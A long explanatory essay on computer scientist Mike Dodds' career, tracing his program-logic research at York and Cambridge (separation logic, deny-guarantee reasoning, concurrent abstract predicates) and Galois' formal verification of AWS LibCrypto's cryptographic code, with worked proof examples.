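# Mike Dodds: from research on program logics to principal scientist at Galois

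## Career outline and the basics of program proof

Mike Dodds is a computer scientist who works on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program or design satisfies a stated property in every case the proof covers. Until 2017 he was an academic in Britain, where he designed logics for reasoning about programs. Since then he has worked at Galois, a research company in Portland, Oregon. Software engineers may have come across the name through AWS-LibCrypto, Amazon Web Services' cryptographic library, because he led the verification of its core code. Readers who follow AI are more likely to know his essays and talks on machine-written proof, such as Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist*, from June 2025, or the University of Washington lecture Dodds gave in April 2026, *What Happens to Software When Proof is Cheap?*

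Dodds received a master's degree in computer systems and software engineering from the University of York in 2004 and a doctorate there under the computer scientist Detlef Plump. From 2008 to 2012 he was a research associate at the University of Cambridge, where he worked with Matthew Parkinson and Peter Sewell on publicly funded projects. He then returned to York as an Anniversary Lecturer, a post roughly equivalent to an American associate professorship. The university created twenty of these lectureships in 2012 and awarded them competitively across all subjects. In his later years as a lecturer, Dodds also held a Royal Society fellowship for work with Microsoft Research. He remained in the post until 2017 and then left for Galois.

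Published accounts differ on the date of Dodds' doctorate and his first job title at Galois. Dodds dates the doctorate to 2009, while Galois' biography, *Mike Dodds*, gives 2008. The biography from HCSS (2026), a conference on high-confidence software whose programme he co-chaired, also gives 2008, but its wording is nearly identical to Galois', so it isn't independent support. He may have finished the thesis in 2008 and received the degree the next year, but that is a guess. Galois announced his hire as "Principal Investigator", but its present page describes him as having joined as Principal Scientist. He has used both titles at once, as "PI / principal scientist", so the difference probably has more to do with labels than with a promotion.

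The dated evidence suggests that Dodds still works at Galois. The University of Washington billed him as a Principal Scientist there in April 2026, and his profile with PLDI (2026), a programming-languages conference for which he reviewed papers, still listed the company on 25 October, although people often leave such profiles out of date. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse*, an essay for philanthropists that was online by August 2026, hints that he may have moved. It leaves him off a list of possible leaders for a new funding effort because he is among those "already running organizations". The essay names no organisation for him and discusses Galois separately. The phrase may only mean that he leads projects, so it is weak evidence that he has changed jobs.

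John Launchbury, who had been a professor at the Oregon Graduate Institute, founded Galois in 1999. He later returned as chief scientist after directing an office of DARPA, the US defence research agency, as Galois announced at the time. One of the company's first major tools was Cryptol, a language for writing cryptographic specifications. Galois released it in 2008 and made it open source in 2014, according to Scott's *Developing Tools for Formal Specification and Verification* (2026).

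In the slides for a December 2024 talk, *Proofs in the Wild*, Dodds described Galois as an employee-owned contract research shop of 110 people, or an "R&D temp agency". Its clients are DARPA and the rest of the defence department, some other US agencies and some private firms. Between 60 and 70 of the staff are technical, which is a large number for the field, since he guessed, with low confidence, that fewer than 1,000 engineers in American industry concentrate on proof, many of them with doctorates.

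One current client is RAND, the policy research organisation, which conceived and funds a project to verify about 1,200 lines of WireGuard, the Linux kernel's code for encrypted network connections. Galois and the firm Math, Inc. are each attempting the verification. According to the project page, *High Voltage*, Galois offers RAND either a machine-checked proof or a detailed account of where the tools fell short.

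In the abstract of a 2025 talk, *What works and doesn't selling formal methods in industry*, Dodds recalled joining Galois to do research and being surprised that he also learned to sell. He wrote that most potential projects are unviable because clients are rational and formal methods are expensive. Even a tiny proof makes it easier to see where the expense comes from.

### A proof about two memory cells

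Much of program proof still rests on a notation that Tony Hoare published in 1969. A Hoare triple, written `{P} C {Q}`, is a claim: if P holds before command C runs, and C finishes, then Q holds afterwards. Suppose the command is `write(x, 1)`, which stores the number 1 in the memory cell at address x. Let `x ↦ 1` mean that there is a cell at address x and it holds 1, and let `x ↦ _` mean that there is a cell at x holding anything at all. The triple for the command is then:

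```
{x ↦ _}  write(x, 1)  {x ↦ 1}
```

The cell holds 1 afterwards, whatever it held before. The precondition matters because writing to an address where the program has no cell is an error. In separation logic, the extension of Hoare's logic that Dodds worked with, a valid triple also guarantees that the command touches no memory beyond what P describes or the command itself allocates. Nobody can therefore prove the triple for this write with an empty precondition. A proof in this logic establishes memory safety, meaning that the program never reads or writes memory it should not, in addition to any other properties it covers.

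If the cell at address y holds 5 before the command runs, it still holds 5 afterward only when x and y are different addresses. When they are the same, the command replaces the 5 with a 1, even though it does not mention y. Programmers call this aliasing, and in Hoare's original logic the prover has to rule it out by hand, adding the assumption that x and y differ. Ten cells require 45 such assumptions, one for each pair.

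John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and colleagues developed separation logic around 2000, largely to get rid of this bookkeeping. They added a connective, `*`, where `P * Q` is true when P and Q hold of separate parts of memory. The formula `x ↦ _ * y ↦ 5` can be true only if x and y are different addresses, since a single cell cannot lie in both parts. For the same reason, `x ↦ 1 * x ↦ 1` is always false.

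The frame rule puts the connective to work:

```
from    {P}  C  {Q}
infer   {P * R}  C  {Q * R}
```

R, the "frame", is any description of memory the command leaves alone. The rule has one side condition: C must not assign a new value to a variable that R mentions. In the example, P is `x ↦ _`, Q is `x ↦ 1` and R is `y ↦ 5`. The command changes the contents of a cell but leaves the variables x and y naming the same addresses as before, so the side condition holds and the rule gives:

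```
{x ↦ _ * y ↦ 5}  write(x, 1)  {x ↦ 1 * y ↦ 5}
```

The prover did not have to examine the command again, because the original triple already guaranteed that the command needs only the cell at x. The `*` means that the cell at y is separate, so the command cannot access it.

Proofs of longer programs work the same way. If `write(y, 7)` comes next, the prover establishes its triple for the cell at y alone, adds `x ↦ 1` as the frame, and joins the two steps to conclude `x ↦ 1 * y ↦ 7`. If a procedure in a large program uses only three cells out of a million, its proof describes only those three, and each caller adds the rest as a frame. The method is harder to apply when several threads use the same cells at the same time, because one thread can change cells that another thread's proof relies on. Dodds spent most of his academic career on this problem.

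### What has to be trusted

The two-cell triple is a specification, a precise statement of what the program should do, and the steps that lead to it are the proof. On paper, a reader checks that each step follows the rules, but for larger software a program called a checker does this. If the checker is reliable, it does not matter where the proof came from, because the checker will reject a bad one.

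Dodds built much of the 2024 talk on this point. In his diagram of a typical tool, the proof is on the untrusted side and comes from a computing cluster named "Proof Search by Miserable Graduate Students". The checker is on the trusted side, with the specification and a model of the program's environment. Finding a proof takes a lot of effort and may not succeed, and the search is hard to audit, whereas checking a proof is easy and deterministic. The proof can come from human insight, a heuristic search or, more recently, an AI model, without any change to the checker.

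By 2026, AI models were writing proofs too long for any human to follow. Smith (2026) reported in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* that Anthropic and the verification company Theorem had used the AI model Claude to prove security properties of the libraries' compiled code. Helwer (2026) writes in *The changing role of finite-state model checking* that an incomprehensible proof is not much of a drawback to someone who trusts the proof system.

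A proof checker does not protect against a wrong specification, because it cannot check whether the property it confirms is the one people wanted. Valim (2026) uses sorting as an example in *Formally verifying Erlang/Elixir programs with embedded Lean proofs*. A type signature stating that a function takes and returns a list of integers is a weak specification, since a function that always returns the empty list satisfies it. Valim proposes stronger properties, but the same function also satisfies the requirements that each element of the output be no larger than the next and that sorting twice give the same result as sorting once. Only the requirement that every input element appear in the output the same number of times excludes it.

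The model of the world can also be wrong. The two-cell proof assumed that a write changes exactly one memory cell and that every core sees the change at once. Multicore processors do not always behave this way, so a proof that assumes they do may not hold on a real machine. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out more generally in *The proof is in the spec* that a checked proof covers its own model and specification, and does not settle whether the code is correct. They write for a company that sells verification services and has an interest in that question, but their point follows from what a proof is.

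Checkers have bugs too. Calling a component "trusted" describes its role and doesn't guarantee its quality. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* reports the results of turning an AI model with hacking skills on several popular verification tools. The model's attacks led to confirmed soundness bugs, which make a tool accept a false claim, in Z3, Rocq, Kani and Verus. ACL2 was the only named tool with none reported. A checker is still far easier to examine than 180 million lines of proof because it is much smaller, and people can run a second, independent checker over the same proof.

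### SMT solvers and proof assistants

Most of this work uses two kinds of tools, which divide the labour between person and machine differently. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, such as the widely used Z3, automatically decides logical formulas of restricted kinds, including those involving arithmetic and arrays. In a proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle, people write proofs as code and the machine checks them.

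The two-cell example suits a solver well. The user describes memory as an array and asks for a counterexample, meaning a memory and values of x and y for which the cell at y holds 5 before the write and something else after it. The solver splits the question into cases. If x equals y, the cell holds 1 after the write, so the solver returns this case as a counterexample and has found the aliasing problem automatically. The user then adds the condition that x and y differ. The write now leaves the cell at y unchanged, so a counterexample would need that cell to be both 5 and not 5. The solver reports that the formula is unsatisfiable, which means that no counterexample exists and the property holds for every memory the formula describes.

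A loop is harder to verify. Take a program that writes 1 into each of n cells in turn. If n is 16, the user can give the solver one long formula describing all sixteen writes. To cover every n, someone has to find an invariant, a statement that is true each time round the loop, such as "after i iterations, the first i cells hold 1 and the others are unchanged". The proof then needs induction, which solvers generally can't do alone. In a proof assistant, the user states the theorem for every n, chooses the induction and works through the cases, and the software checks each step.

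In 2024, Dodds described the resulting trade-off as he saw it in industry. Encoding a whole system as a formula for a solver is fully automatic and exhaustive, but it works only for small systems, such as a processor's arithmetic unit or a single encryption algorithm. Proof assistants can prove deep properties of something as large as an operating system kernel, but the work takes experts a long time and is extremely expensive per line of code. Changing the verified system costs as much again.

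Dodds counted SMT solvers among the untrusted sources of proof, which is right for tools that recheck the solver's answer. But many verification tools accept an answer of "unsatisfiable" without rechecking it, so their users have to trust the solver.

RAND's two contractors both chose proof assistants for the WireGuard code. Galois is using Rocq with VST, a toolchain that applies separation logic to C programs, and Math, Inc. is using Lean. Both are using AI to write the proofs, and Galois hopes to cut the labour from person-years to person-days.

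## Designing logics for concurrent programs at York and Cambridge

Dodds's work on graphs led him to program logic. His doctoral thesis, *Graph Transformation and Pointer Structures* (2008), treats a program's memory as a graph whose nodes are memory cells and whose edges are the pointers between them. Rewriting rules define the shapes a data structure may take. For a linked list, one rule could delete the first cell and make the next one the new start. A graph is a list if applying this rule repeatedly leaves only an end marker.

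The thesis grew out of a York project to build tools that check the shapes of data structures without running the program. According to the University of York's *Safe Pointers by Graph Transformation*, Adam Bakewell wrote a command-line checker, and Dodds built the checks into a version of C. He described this work in a paper with his supervisor, Detlef Plump. Speed was a practical obstacle, because finding where a rule applies can mean searching the whole graph. In a 2006 paper, Dodds gave conditions under which applying a rule takes the same time on a graph of any size. For example, the graph must have a uniquely labelled root, and every node in the rule's pattern must be reachable from the root.

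Separation logic describes the same structures with formulas. In "From Hyperedge Replacement to Separation Logic and Back", also from 2008, Dodds showed how to translate between the two. A hyperedge is an edge that can join any number of nodes, and a hyperedge-replacement grammar builds a graph by replacing labelled hyperedges with larger pieces. A stretch of linked list from x to y shows the idea:

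```
list(x, y)  =  x ↦ y   or, for some z,   x ↦ z * list(z, y)
```

This formula is a recursive definition in separation logic. It can also be read as a grammar with two replacement rules. An edge labelled "list" becomes either a single pointer or a pointer followed by another "list" edge. Each replacement adds new pointers and never reuses old ones, which matches the separation that `*` requires.

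The translation covers only a fragment of separation logic, and Dodds showed that hyperedge replacement cannot express several operators of the full logic. Known limits on the grammars also apply to formulas in the fragment. For example, no context-free grammar of this kind can generate his 2006 test case, balanced binary trees with pointers back up the tree, so no formula in the fragment can define it either.

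### Threads that share memory

When several threads run at once, the order of their steps varies from run to run. Two threads of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways. Peter O'Hearn's concurrent separation logic avoids considering them all when the threads use separate memory. The prover verifies each thread alone and joins the results:

```
from    {P1} C1 {Q1}   and   {P2} C2 {Q2}
infer   {P1 * P2}  C1 || C2  {Q1 * Q2}
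```

Here `C1 || C2` runs the two commands side by side. Dodds spent his Cambridge years on programs whose threads do share memory.

Rely-guarantee reasoning, an older method that Cliff Jones developed in the early 1980s, handles some of these programs. The prover gives each thread two sets of changes to the shared state. The rely contains the changes that other threads may make, and the guarantee contains those that the thread itself may make. Every fact in the thread's proof must be stable, meaning that no change in the rely can make it false. If other threads may increase x, for instance, the proof can use x ≥ 3 but not x = 3. To combine the proofs of two threads that run in parallel, the prover checks that each thread's guarantee lies within the other's rely.

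The rely and guarantee stay the same throughout a command. That suits a construct that starts two threads together and waits for both, but real programs start a thread with `fork` and wait for it with `join`, perhaps much later. Dodds, Feng and colleagues (2009), in *Deny-Guarantee Reasoning*, illustrated the problem with a six-line program:

```
x := 0
t1 := fork (if x == 1 then error;  x := 1)
t2 := fork (x := 2;  if x == 3 then error)
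join t1
x := 2
join t2
```

The program always ends with x equal to 2, and neither error can occur. The main thread waits for t1 before its own write, so the last write comes from either t2 or the main thread, and both write 2. Rely-guarantee reasoning cannot prove this. t1 writes 1, so the main thread's rely must allow writes of 1, even after t1 has finished, which makes x = 2 unstable.

### Splitting the right to interfere

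Dodds and his co-authors Xinyu Feng, Matthew Parkinson and Viktor Vafeiadis borrowed their solution from separation logic. In deny-guarantee logic, `*` also divides the right to change shared variables into pieces that threads can pass around. For each possible change, such as setting x to 3, a thread holds one of four permissions:

| Permission | May this thread make the change? | May other threads make it? |
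|---|---|---|
| Full | Yes | No |
| Guarantee | Yes | Yes |
| Deny | No | No |
| None | No | Yes |

A thread with full permission can split it into two denies or two guarantees and hand one to another thread. Each piece carries a fraction, and the fractions must add up to 1 before a thread can restore full permission from the pieces. Threads cannot combine a deny with a guarantee for the same change, so the two never coexist.

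The fractions keep track of where the sets overlap. A simpler definition of `*` would merge the old rely sets by intersection and the guarantee sets by union, but the authors rejected it because it loses this information, which their soundness proof needs.

For the six-line program, the proof begins by dividing full permission over everything into these pieces:

- T1: full permission to set x to 1
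- G2: half a guarantee for setting x to 2 (two copies)
- D3: half a deny for setting x to 3 (two copies)
- L: full permission for every other change

The main thread's holdings then change as the program runs:

| After this step | The main thread holds |
|---|---|
| `x := 0` | T1, G2, G2, D3, D3, L |
| `t1 := fork ...` | G2, G2, D3, D3, L |
| `t2 := fork ...` | G2, D3, L |
| `join t1` | T1, G2, D3, L |
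| `x := 2` | T1, G2, D3, L |
| `join t2` | T1, G2, G2, D3, D3, L |

At the first fork, t1 receives T1 and the fact that x is not 1. No other thread can now write 1, so x is still not 1 when t1 checks it, and the error cannot occur. The main thread gets a token recording that t1 will return T1 when it ends.

The second fork gives t2 one G2 and one D3. G2 lets t2 write 2, and D3 means no thread can write 3, so t2's error check is safe too. Full permission over writes of 3 would also have protected t2, but the main thread needs a share of that protection before t2 finishes.

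Joining t1 exchanges the token for T1. When the main thread then writes 2, its permissions stop other threads from writing any value except 2. Thread t2 may still write 2, but this leaves x unchanged, so x = 2 is stable and remains true to the end.

The authors proved the logic sound, showed that every rely-guarantee proof translates into it, and formalised all of this in Isabelle. Their language was very small, with a fixed set of global variables and atomic steps. They argued that the method extends to allocated memory, but left locks stored in that memory for future work, partly because such a lock can refer to itself.

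### The lock and the "fiction of disjointness"

A programmer who uses a lock should not have to reason about the permissions inside it. Dinsdale-Young, Dodds and colleagues (2010), in *Concurrent Abstract Predicates*, designed a logic that hides them. Thomas Dinsdale-Young and Philippa Gardner were at Imperial College London, and Parkinson and Vafeiadis were again co-authors. The client, meaning the code that uses the lock, sees only this:

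```
{isLock(x)}   lock(x)    {isLock(x) * Locked(x)}
{Locked(x)}   unlock(x)  {emp}

isLock(x)  is equivalent to  isLock(x) * isLock(x)
Locked(x) * Locked(x)  is false
```

`isLock(x)` means that the thread may try to take the lock at x, and `Locked(x)` means that the thread holds it. After unlocking, the thread has `emp`, an empty claim. The third line lets any number of threads share the right to try for the lock, while the last allows only one holder. A thread that called `lock(x)` twice in a row would end up with `Locked(x) * Locked(x)`, which is false. A Hoare triple with a false postcondition describes a command that never finishes, which is correct here because the second call would wait forever.

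In the simpler of the paper's two implementations, the cell at x contains 0 when the lock is free and 1 when a thread holds it. `lock` repeats a compare-and-swap until it succeeds. This atomic instruction sets the cell to 1 only if it contains 0. The cell is in a shared region, together with a permission to unlock. Taking the lock moves the permission from the region to the thread, and releasing the lock puts it back.

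`Locked(x)` stands for two hidden facts: the thread has the only permission to unlock, and the cell contains 1. Other threads cannot make it false because they cannot take a lock that is already taken or release it without the permission. Whoever writes the lock proves this stability once, and clients never have to consider it.

The second implementation is the ticketed lock that Linux used at the time, in which each thread takes a number and waits for its turn. It works differently from the first but meets the same specification, so a client's proof stays valid if a programmer swaps one lock for the other.

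Dodds and his co-authors then used the lock to build a set that several threads can change. If the set contains 5 and 6, one thread can hold the predicate "the set contains 5, which I control" while another holds the same for 6. The two predicates combine with `*`, so the proof that one thread deletes its element can ignore the other thread. In memory, however, the set is stored as a linked list, and both threads traverse it and may alter neighbouring pointers. Dodds and his co-authors called this a "fiction of disjointness", a phrase from earlier work by Dinsdale-Young, Gardner and Mark Wheelhouse. In *Recovering Disjointness from Concurrent Sharing*, Dodds (2012) explained that the fiction is useful because the sharing inside a module is often irrelevant to its clients.

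Proofs in the logic were somewhat more complex than in two earlier logics, RGSep and SAGL, as its designers acknowledged. Such subtle logics are also easy to get wrong. Dodds, Suresh Jagannathan and Parkinson later attached a notice to *Modular Reasoning for Deterministic Parallelism* (2011), reporting that Kasper Svendsen had found a bug that made its reasoning unsound in certain corner cases. They believed they could fix the specifications.

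Two of the designers, Dinsdale-Young and Gardner, later worked with da Rocha Pinto on *TaDA*, which extended the 2010 logic of concurrent abstract predicates with atomicity, so that specifications can describe an operation as taking effect at a single instant. Iris, a 2015 framework now widely used in the field, also hides shared state behind abstract predicates. It replaces the 2010 logic's built-in actions and permissions with invariants and a general kind of bookkeeping, from which users can construct their own permissions.

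### A bug in Version 7 Unix

Also in 2010, *Explicit Stabilisation for Modular Rely-Guarantee Reasoning*, by Wickerson, Dodds and Parkinson, applied related ideas to real code. Rely-guarantee proofs normally include a separate stability check at each step. The paper builds stability into the assertions instead. It writes `⌈p⌉` for p weakened just enough to be stable, and `⌊p⌋` for p strengthened just enough. If other threads can only increase x, then `⌈x = 0⌉` is x ≥ 0 and `⌊x ≠ 0⌋` is x > 0. A library's author can therefore write one specification without knowing what other threads will do, and each client supplies those details later.

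Their test case was the memory manager of Version 7 Unix, in which `malloc` allocates blocks of memory and `free` releases them. The program is sequential, but the same reasoning applies because other clients may call these routines between one client's calls, and the prover can treat their calls as interference. The main thing to prove is that a block stays allocated until its owner frees it.

The proof failed because of `allocp`, a pointer the manager keeps as a shortcut to a good place to begin the next search. The proof needed `allocp` always to point to the boundary of a block. While searching, `malloc` merges neighbouring free blocks, but if the search then fails, it does not update `allocp`, which can be left pointing into the middle of a merged block.

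The paper gives an example with two free one-word blocks and `allocp` pointing to the second. A request for 1,000 words fails but merges the blocks. The next request, for one word, starts at the stale pointer and succeeds. A request for three words then wraps round to the start of memory and receives a block containing the word already allocated. Two parts of a program now own the same memory, and each can overwrite the other's data.

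They ran the example and confirmed that the bug was real. Their abstract describes the bug as twenty years old, but the paper dates it to 1979, which makes it about 31. They completed the proof on paper for a version of the code without the shortcut. The proof covers safety but does not show that `malloc` always finishes.

### The time-stamped stack

In 2015 Dodds helped to design a new algorithm as well as its proof. A stack returns the most recently added element first. When many threads push elements on and pop them off, they usually compete for access to the top. In *A Scalable, Correct Time-Stamped Stack*, Dodds, Haas and Kirsch (2015) reduced this competition by leaving some elements unordered. The standard of correctness, linearizability, requires a concurrent run to match some run in which operations happen one at a time and those that did not overlap keep their original order. If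 two pushes overlap, either order is acceptable, so the stack can leave their elements unordered.

In their design, each thread pushes elements into its own pool and then timestamps them. To pop, a thread searches all the pools for the youngest element and claims it with a compare-and-swap. The fastest version uses time intervals as timestamps and treats overlapping intervals as unordered. Several elements can then count as the top, so popping threads collide less often. Slowing pushes down by a few microseconds even improves overall performance, because longer intervals overlap more. At the best delay, a pop needed 1.009 attempts on average.

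The usual way to prove linearizability is to find a point in the code at which each operation takes effect. This doesn't work for this stack, because a later pop may settle the order of two pushes long after both have finished. Building on a method that Thomas Henzinger and colleagues devised for queues, the authors proved that a partial order is enough. The prover must order pushes relative to pops, under conditions that rule out removing elements in the wrong order, but can leave overlapping pushes unordered among themselves. They checked this general theorem in Isabelle and applied it to their stack in a written proof.

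In tests on a 40-core Intel server and a 64-core AMD server, half the threads pushed a million elements each and the other half popped them. With many threads and heavy competition, the new stack ran about twice as fast as the elimination-backoff stack, in which an overlapping push and pop can cancel each other out. Dodds and his co-authors knew of no faster existing stack. They had tuned both stacks for the highest thread counts, so the twofold speedup applies to conditions that suit the new design. The advantage was smaller with less competition.

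The fastest version also depends on an x86 instruction that reads the processor's cycle counter. If the counters on different cores disagree, the stack can return elements in the wrong order despite the proof. The authors saw no such errors but had heard that older processors do not synchronise the counters. They advised programmers to test the instruction on substantially different hardware.

### Memory models and automated proofs

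C and C++ raise a similar difficulty, because their rules allow threads to see writes in different orders. Dodds worked on this problem with Mark Batty and Alexey Gotsman, and their 2013 paper covered how to specify libraries whose clients can observe such effects. A short paper in 2014 was a warning about the language rules themselves, which permit apparently impossible cycles of cause and effect. If one thread copies x into y while another copies y into x, the rules can allow both to end up with 42, even though nothing in the program produces that number. As a result, two programs that each look safe can fail when combined. In 2018 the three published a way to check a compiler optimisation by examining only the block of code it changes, along with a tool that does this automatically.

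In 2015, Dodds won a Royal Society Industry Fellowship, also to work on automation. It paid for two years of collaboration with Microsoft Research in Cambridge on a project that Galois described as automatically verifying high-performance concurrent algorithms. Dodds developed Starling, a tool with the same aim, with Matt Windsor, Ben Simner and Parkinson. He co-supervised Windsor's doctorate at York.

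By then, logics could handle the most complex concurrent algorithms, but Windsor, Dodds and colleagues noted in *Starling* (2017) that many were hard to use and most had no automated tools. With Starling, the user annotates a program with the information each thread holds at each point, such as "this thread has the lock", and the tool turns the annotations into conditions that an ordinary solver for sequential programs can check. The team used the SMT solver Z3 for algorithms on shared variables and another solver, GRASShopper, for those that allocate memory.

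They verified Linux's ticketed lock, which Dodds and his colleagues had proved correct by hand in 2010. They also verified the programming language Rust's atomic reference counter, which tracks how many parts of a program still use a piece of data. The solver checked the individual steps, but a person still had to write the annotations.

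## Verifying software already in use at Galois

As an academic, Dodds could pick programs that suited his logic, or design new ones, but Galois's clients already had programs and rarely wanted them changed. The best documented of these client projects is the proof of AWS LibCrypto, a library descended from OpenSSL through Google's variant, BoringSSL. Much of the internet uses OpenSSL for encryption.

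*Verified Cryptographic Code for Everybody* (Boston, Breese et al., 2021) describes proofs for two of the library's algorithms. AES-256-GCM encrypts data and detects tampering, and SHA-384 computes a 384-bit fingerprint of a message. Google's BoringSSL used identical code for both, so the proofs applied to it as well. Dodds is one of the paper's seven authors, who are listed alphabetically and six of whom are from Galois. Galois credits him with leading its long collaboration with AWS on the library.

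### Choosing the code and writing the specification

Verified cryptographic libraries already existed. One of them, EverCrypt, whose developers wrote code and proof together, could match the speed of hand-tuned OpenSSL. But few people used these libraries, and AWS had reasons to keep its own code, since engineers had tested and audited it for years and it held government certification.

Cryptographic code is also a good target for verification because each algorithm is small and rarely changes, and a public standard defines what it should compute. The team picked one cipher and one hash function, both in use at AWS, to represent different kinds of algorithm.

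The next step was to decide which threats the proof should cover. Dodds (2022) distinguished two in *Formally Verifying Industry Cryptography*. A memory error could let an attacker take over the machine, while a wrong calculation could expose the messages. The AWS proofs address both, but they do not cover attacks that infer secrets from how long the code takes to run, or show that AES itself is hard to break.

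The standards are in English, which no tool can check code against, so engineers restate them in Cryptol. One small function inside SHA-384 becomes a single line:

```
S0 x = (x >>> 28) ^ (x >>> 34) ^ (x >>> 39)
```

Here x is a 64-bit number, `>>>` rotates its bits to the right and `^` is exclusive-or (XOR), which compares two numbers bit by bit. Cryptographers can compare a line like this with the standard, and engineers can run it on test inputs. The specifications of the two algorithms took 435 lines, and another 168 lines described the eight functions that other programs use to call them.

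### Memory safety first

The proof tool, SAW (Software Analysis Workbench), runs a function on symbols instead of particular numbers. If a function doubles its input x and adds one, SAW's result is the formula 2x + 1. Engineers first describe the memory the function may use, including which buffers exist and how long they are. This description is much like the precondition of a separation-logic triple. At every read or write, SAW must prove that the access is valid for all inputs that fit the description. If it gets through the whole function this way, the function is memory safe under those conditions.

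The team usually does this before specifying what the function should compute. Tools are most likely to hit a fatal problem at this stage, so the team benefits from finding out early. Later failures are also easier to diagnose, because engineers can rule out memory errors.

AWS LibCrypto mixes C with x86 assembly code, so Galois had to extend SAW to handle the combination. Galois engineers took the meaning of each instruction from Intel's manual, although they knew that such manuals contain errors. They argued that most errors would make the proof fail, since a small error in a cryptographic calculation changes the output completely.

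### Proving that the code matches

SAW also converts the Cryptol specification into a formula and asks an SMT solver whether the two formulas can ever differ. On simpler code this often works without help. On these two algorithms it often failed, because programmers had optimised the code so heavily. The assembly code for `S0`, for instance, never rotates by 34 or 39:

| Step | Value after the step |
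|---|---|
| Start | x |
| Rotate by 5 | x>>>5 |
| XOR with x | (x>>>5) ^ x |
| Rotate by 6 | (x>>>11) ^ (x>>>6) |
| XOR with x | (x>>>11) ^ (x>>>6) ^ x |
| Rotate by 28 | (x>>>39) ^ (x>>>34) ^ (x>>>28) |

The last line equals the specification, and a solver can confirm this when given only the two expressions. In the real program, instructions for other parts of SHA-384 sit between these steps to keep the processor busy, and nothing marks the result as `S0`. The solver then fails to match the result to the specification.

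The engineers supplied it as a rewrite rule. The solver first proved that the code's expression equals `S0 x` for every x. SAW then replaced the expression with `S0` wherever it occurred and had the solver treat `S0` as a black box. Because both formulas now used `S0`, the solver no longer needed its definition. One SHA-384 function needed 30 such rules. Choosing them takes judgement, because hiding a function's definition can make a problem unsolvable if the rest of the proof depends on that definition.

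Both algorithms were too large for SAW to run symbolically in one piece, so the team started with the innermost functions and worked outwards. Once SAW had verified a function, it used that function's short specification in place of its code whenever another function called it. The intermediate specifications, rewrite rules and scripts came to 1,286 lines, which nobody has to trust because SAW checks them.

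Dodds explained in 2022 that optimised code is hard to verify because each optimisation moves it one step further from the obvious way to write it, and each step needs a small theorem to show that the code's behaviour hasn't changed. A cloud service may call one algorithm millions of times a second, so even tiny speedups are worthwhile, and programmers have added dozens or hundreds of optimisations over the years. A few hard steps account for most of the verification effort. In the slide deck *Verified Cryptography for Everybody*, Dodds (2023) offered the rule "Software that was difficult to write will be difficult to verify", which he labelled a joke.

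### What the proof cost

The two proofs took six calendar months and about nine person-months, with a core team of four engineers. Boston and colleagues called this an upper bound, because it includes improvements to SAW.

These proofs covered only fixed input sizes. The team chose sizes that exercised every branch of the code and inspected the loops by hand for problems at other sizes. Galois later proved a version for any size. Dodds recalled in Galois' *What Works (and Doesn't) Selling Formal Methods* that the two theorems look almost the same, but the second took nearly as much work as the first. He wrote of "key-sizes", although the 2021 paper fixed the length of the input, and an AES-256 key always has 256 bits. He attributed the extra work to "technical reasons". The loops are probably the reason, since a proof for every length needs induction.

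### How verified code can still have bugs

The 2021 proofs assume that the library's functions for allocating and freeing memory work correctly. They also rely on SAW, the solvers, the compiler and the hardware. Galois wrote the client a page of 30 or 40 caveats explaining what the proofs did and did not mean. AWS publishes a table that gives each verified algorithm short labels. The labels for AES-KW, a key-wrapping algorithm, include `InputLength`, which means that the proof covers only certain input lengths.

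A bug can therefore be in code that the proof never covered, or appear when another program breaks one of the proof's assumptions. If the specification requires a positive number and the caller passes a negative one, the proof guarantees nothing. The specification itself can also be wrong, and Boston and colleagues considered this the most likely source of accidental error. At least one member of the verification team and one AWS expert reviewed every line.

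The team also acknowledged that tools like SAW have soundness bugs, so trusting a result means trusting the people who produced it. They claimed only that engineers working in good faith were unlikely to produce a false proof by accident.

Caveats also get lost inside the client's organisation. In Dodds' caricature, the client's engineers simplify them, the chief technology officer hears only the results, and the publicity team announces that the system has no bugs. When someone finds a bug, the discovery can damage trust in formal verification as a whole, even if the bug was in unverified code.

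### Rerunning the proof on every change

Galois built its proofs into continuous integration, the system that tests each change before a team accepts it. Clients generally allowed under an hour for the proofs to run, and often under 20 minutes. Large SAW proofs can run for several hours, so engineers split them into parts that run in parallel. For AWS LibCrypto, the complete check took 30 minutes on private machines, and a reduced version took about 25 on GitHub.

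*Formal Methods at Scale*, by Dodds, Launchbury and Magill, points out that a failing proof blocks the release and that the client's engineers typically can't repair it. If the proof fails without good reason, they are likely to switch it off. Many small code changes need no change to the proof, because the solver finds the answer again. But solvers are sensitive, and a harmless edit can sometimes make one fail.

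By May 2024, the proofs had grown to about 10,000 lines of SAW proof (AWS 2024). The elliptic-curve work also required two proof assistants, Coq and HOL Light, and came to more than 20,000 lines in total. AWS has since verified code for other processors, including a decryption routine for Arm chips that accepts inputs from 16 bytes to 16 megabytes, which it described in *Formally verified AES-XTS*. Dodds' own part had ended by 2022, when a conference biography said he "previously led" the collaboration.

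### s2n, blst and the proof team

That biography accompanied a talk by Mike Dodds and his Galois colleague Joey Dodds, who are easy to confuse in citations. Joey, not Mike, is an author of the 2018 paper on s2n, Amazon's library for the TLS protocol that secures web connections. The 2020 announcement of the blst project also carries the name J. Dodds. Mike wrote about both as work by Galois' team, and Galois says that he led "several" cryptography projects without listing them all, so his own share in these two is uncertain.

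The team began with two building blocks of s2n, message authentication (HMAC) and random-number generation, and then moved to the protocol code. These parts were easier to verify than AWS LibCrypto because they were in C and Amazon had designed s2n with assurance in mind. The HMAC proof had four layers. The top layer was an existing Coq proof that the algorithm's output is indistinguishable from random data, and the bottom layer used SAW to connect the specification to the code. When programmers changed the code, Galois usually had to repair only the bottom layer.

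Galois verified all the operations of blst, a library for digital signatures. Dodds judged this proof ten times as complex as the s2n HMAC proof, based on factors including the size and optimisation of the code. He credited the progress to a team that had stayed mostly the same for five years and to many small improvements rather than a single breakthrough.

The team spent most of its time on proofs that did not yet work, so Dodds wanted tools that help engineers find out why a proof fails. Researchers tend to neglect such tools in favour of demonstrations that succeed. Almost every project also required changes to SAW. Dodds called this way of working "inherently nonscalable", because it requires a team that builds proof tools, and few such teams exist.

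### PDF and the Daedalus language

Parsers, which turn a file or message into data a program can use, are the first code to handle an attacker's input. A file format might call for a number n followed by n bytes. If n is 1,000 but only ten bytes remain, a C parser that doesn't check n against the bytes remaining reads 990 bytes that belong to something else.

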